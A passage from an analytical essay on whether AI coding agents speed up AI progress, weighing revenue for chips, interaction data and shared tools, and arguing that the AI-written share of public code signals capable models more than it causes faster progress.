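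Davidson's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would find the method within months. Reed's objection seems stronger for skills with slow or unclear feedback, such as planning a research programme, than for programming. Either way, more public code would help little, because programming examples are already plentiful and results are fairly easy to check. AI-written code can also provide practice environments, as one laboratory employee's thousand environments show, but someone still has to know what a good answer looks like.

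### A cause of faster progress, or a sign of it?

Money looks like the strongest of these routes. It is the only one with large published figures, and it pays for chips, which faster coding can't supply. Interaction data probably comes next, although its benefits outside coding are uncertain. Shared tools have produced modest savings. There is hardly any evidence yet that wider access has changed the pace of AI progress.

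The AI-written share of public code is a poor measure of any of these routes. Anthropic earns money from the tokens people use, whether or not they publish or even keep the code. If every hobbyist on GitHub stopped using agents, the AI-written share of new public projects would fall sharply, but Anthropic would keep most of its business customers. If those customers left instead, the public share might barely change even as Anthropic lost the revenue that pays for new chips.

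A high public share is therefore mainly a sign of capable models. Better models make outside programmers more willing to use agents and make the laboratories' researchers more productive, so the public share and the researchers' productivity would rise together even if neither affected the other.
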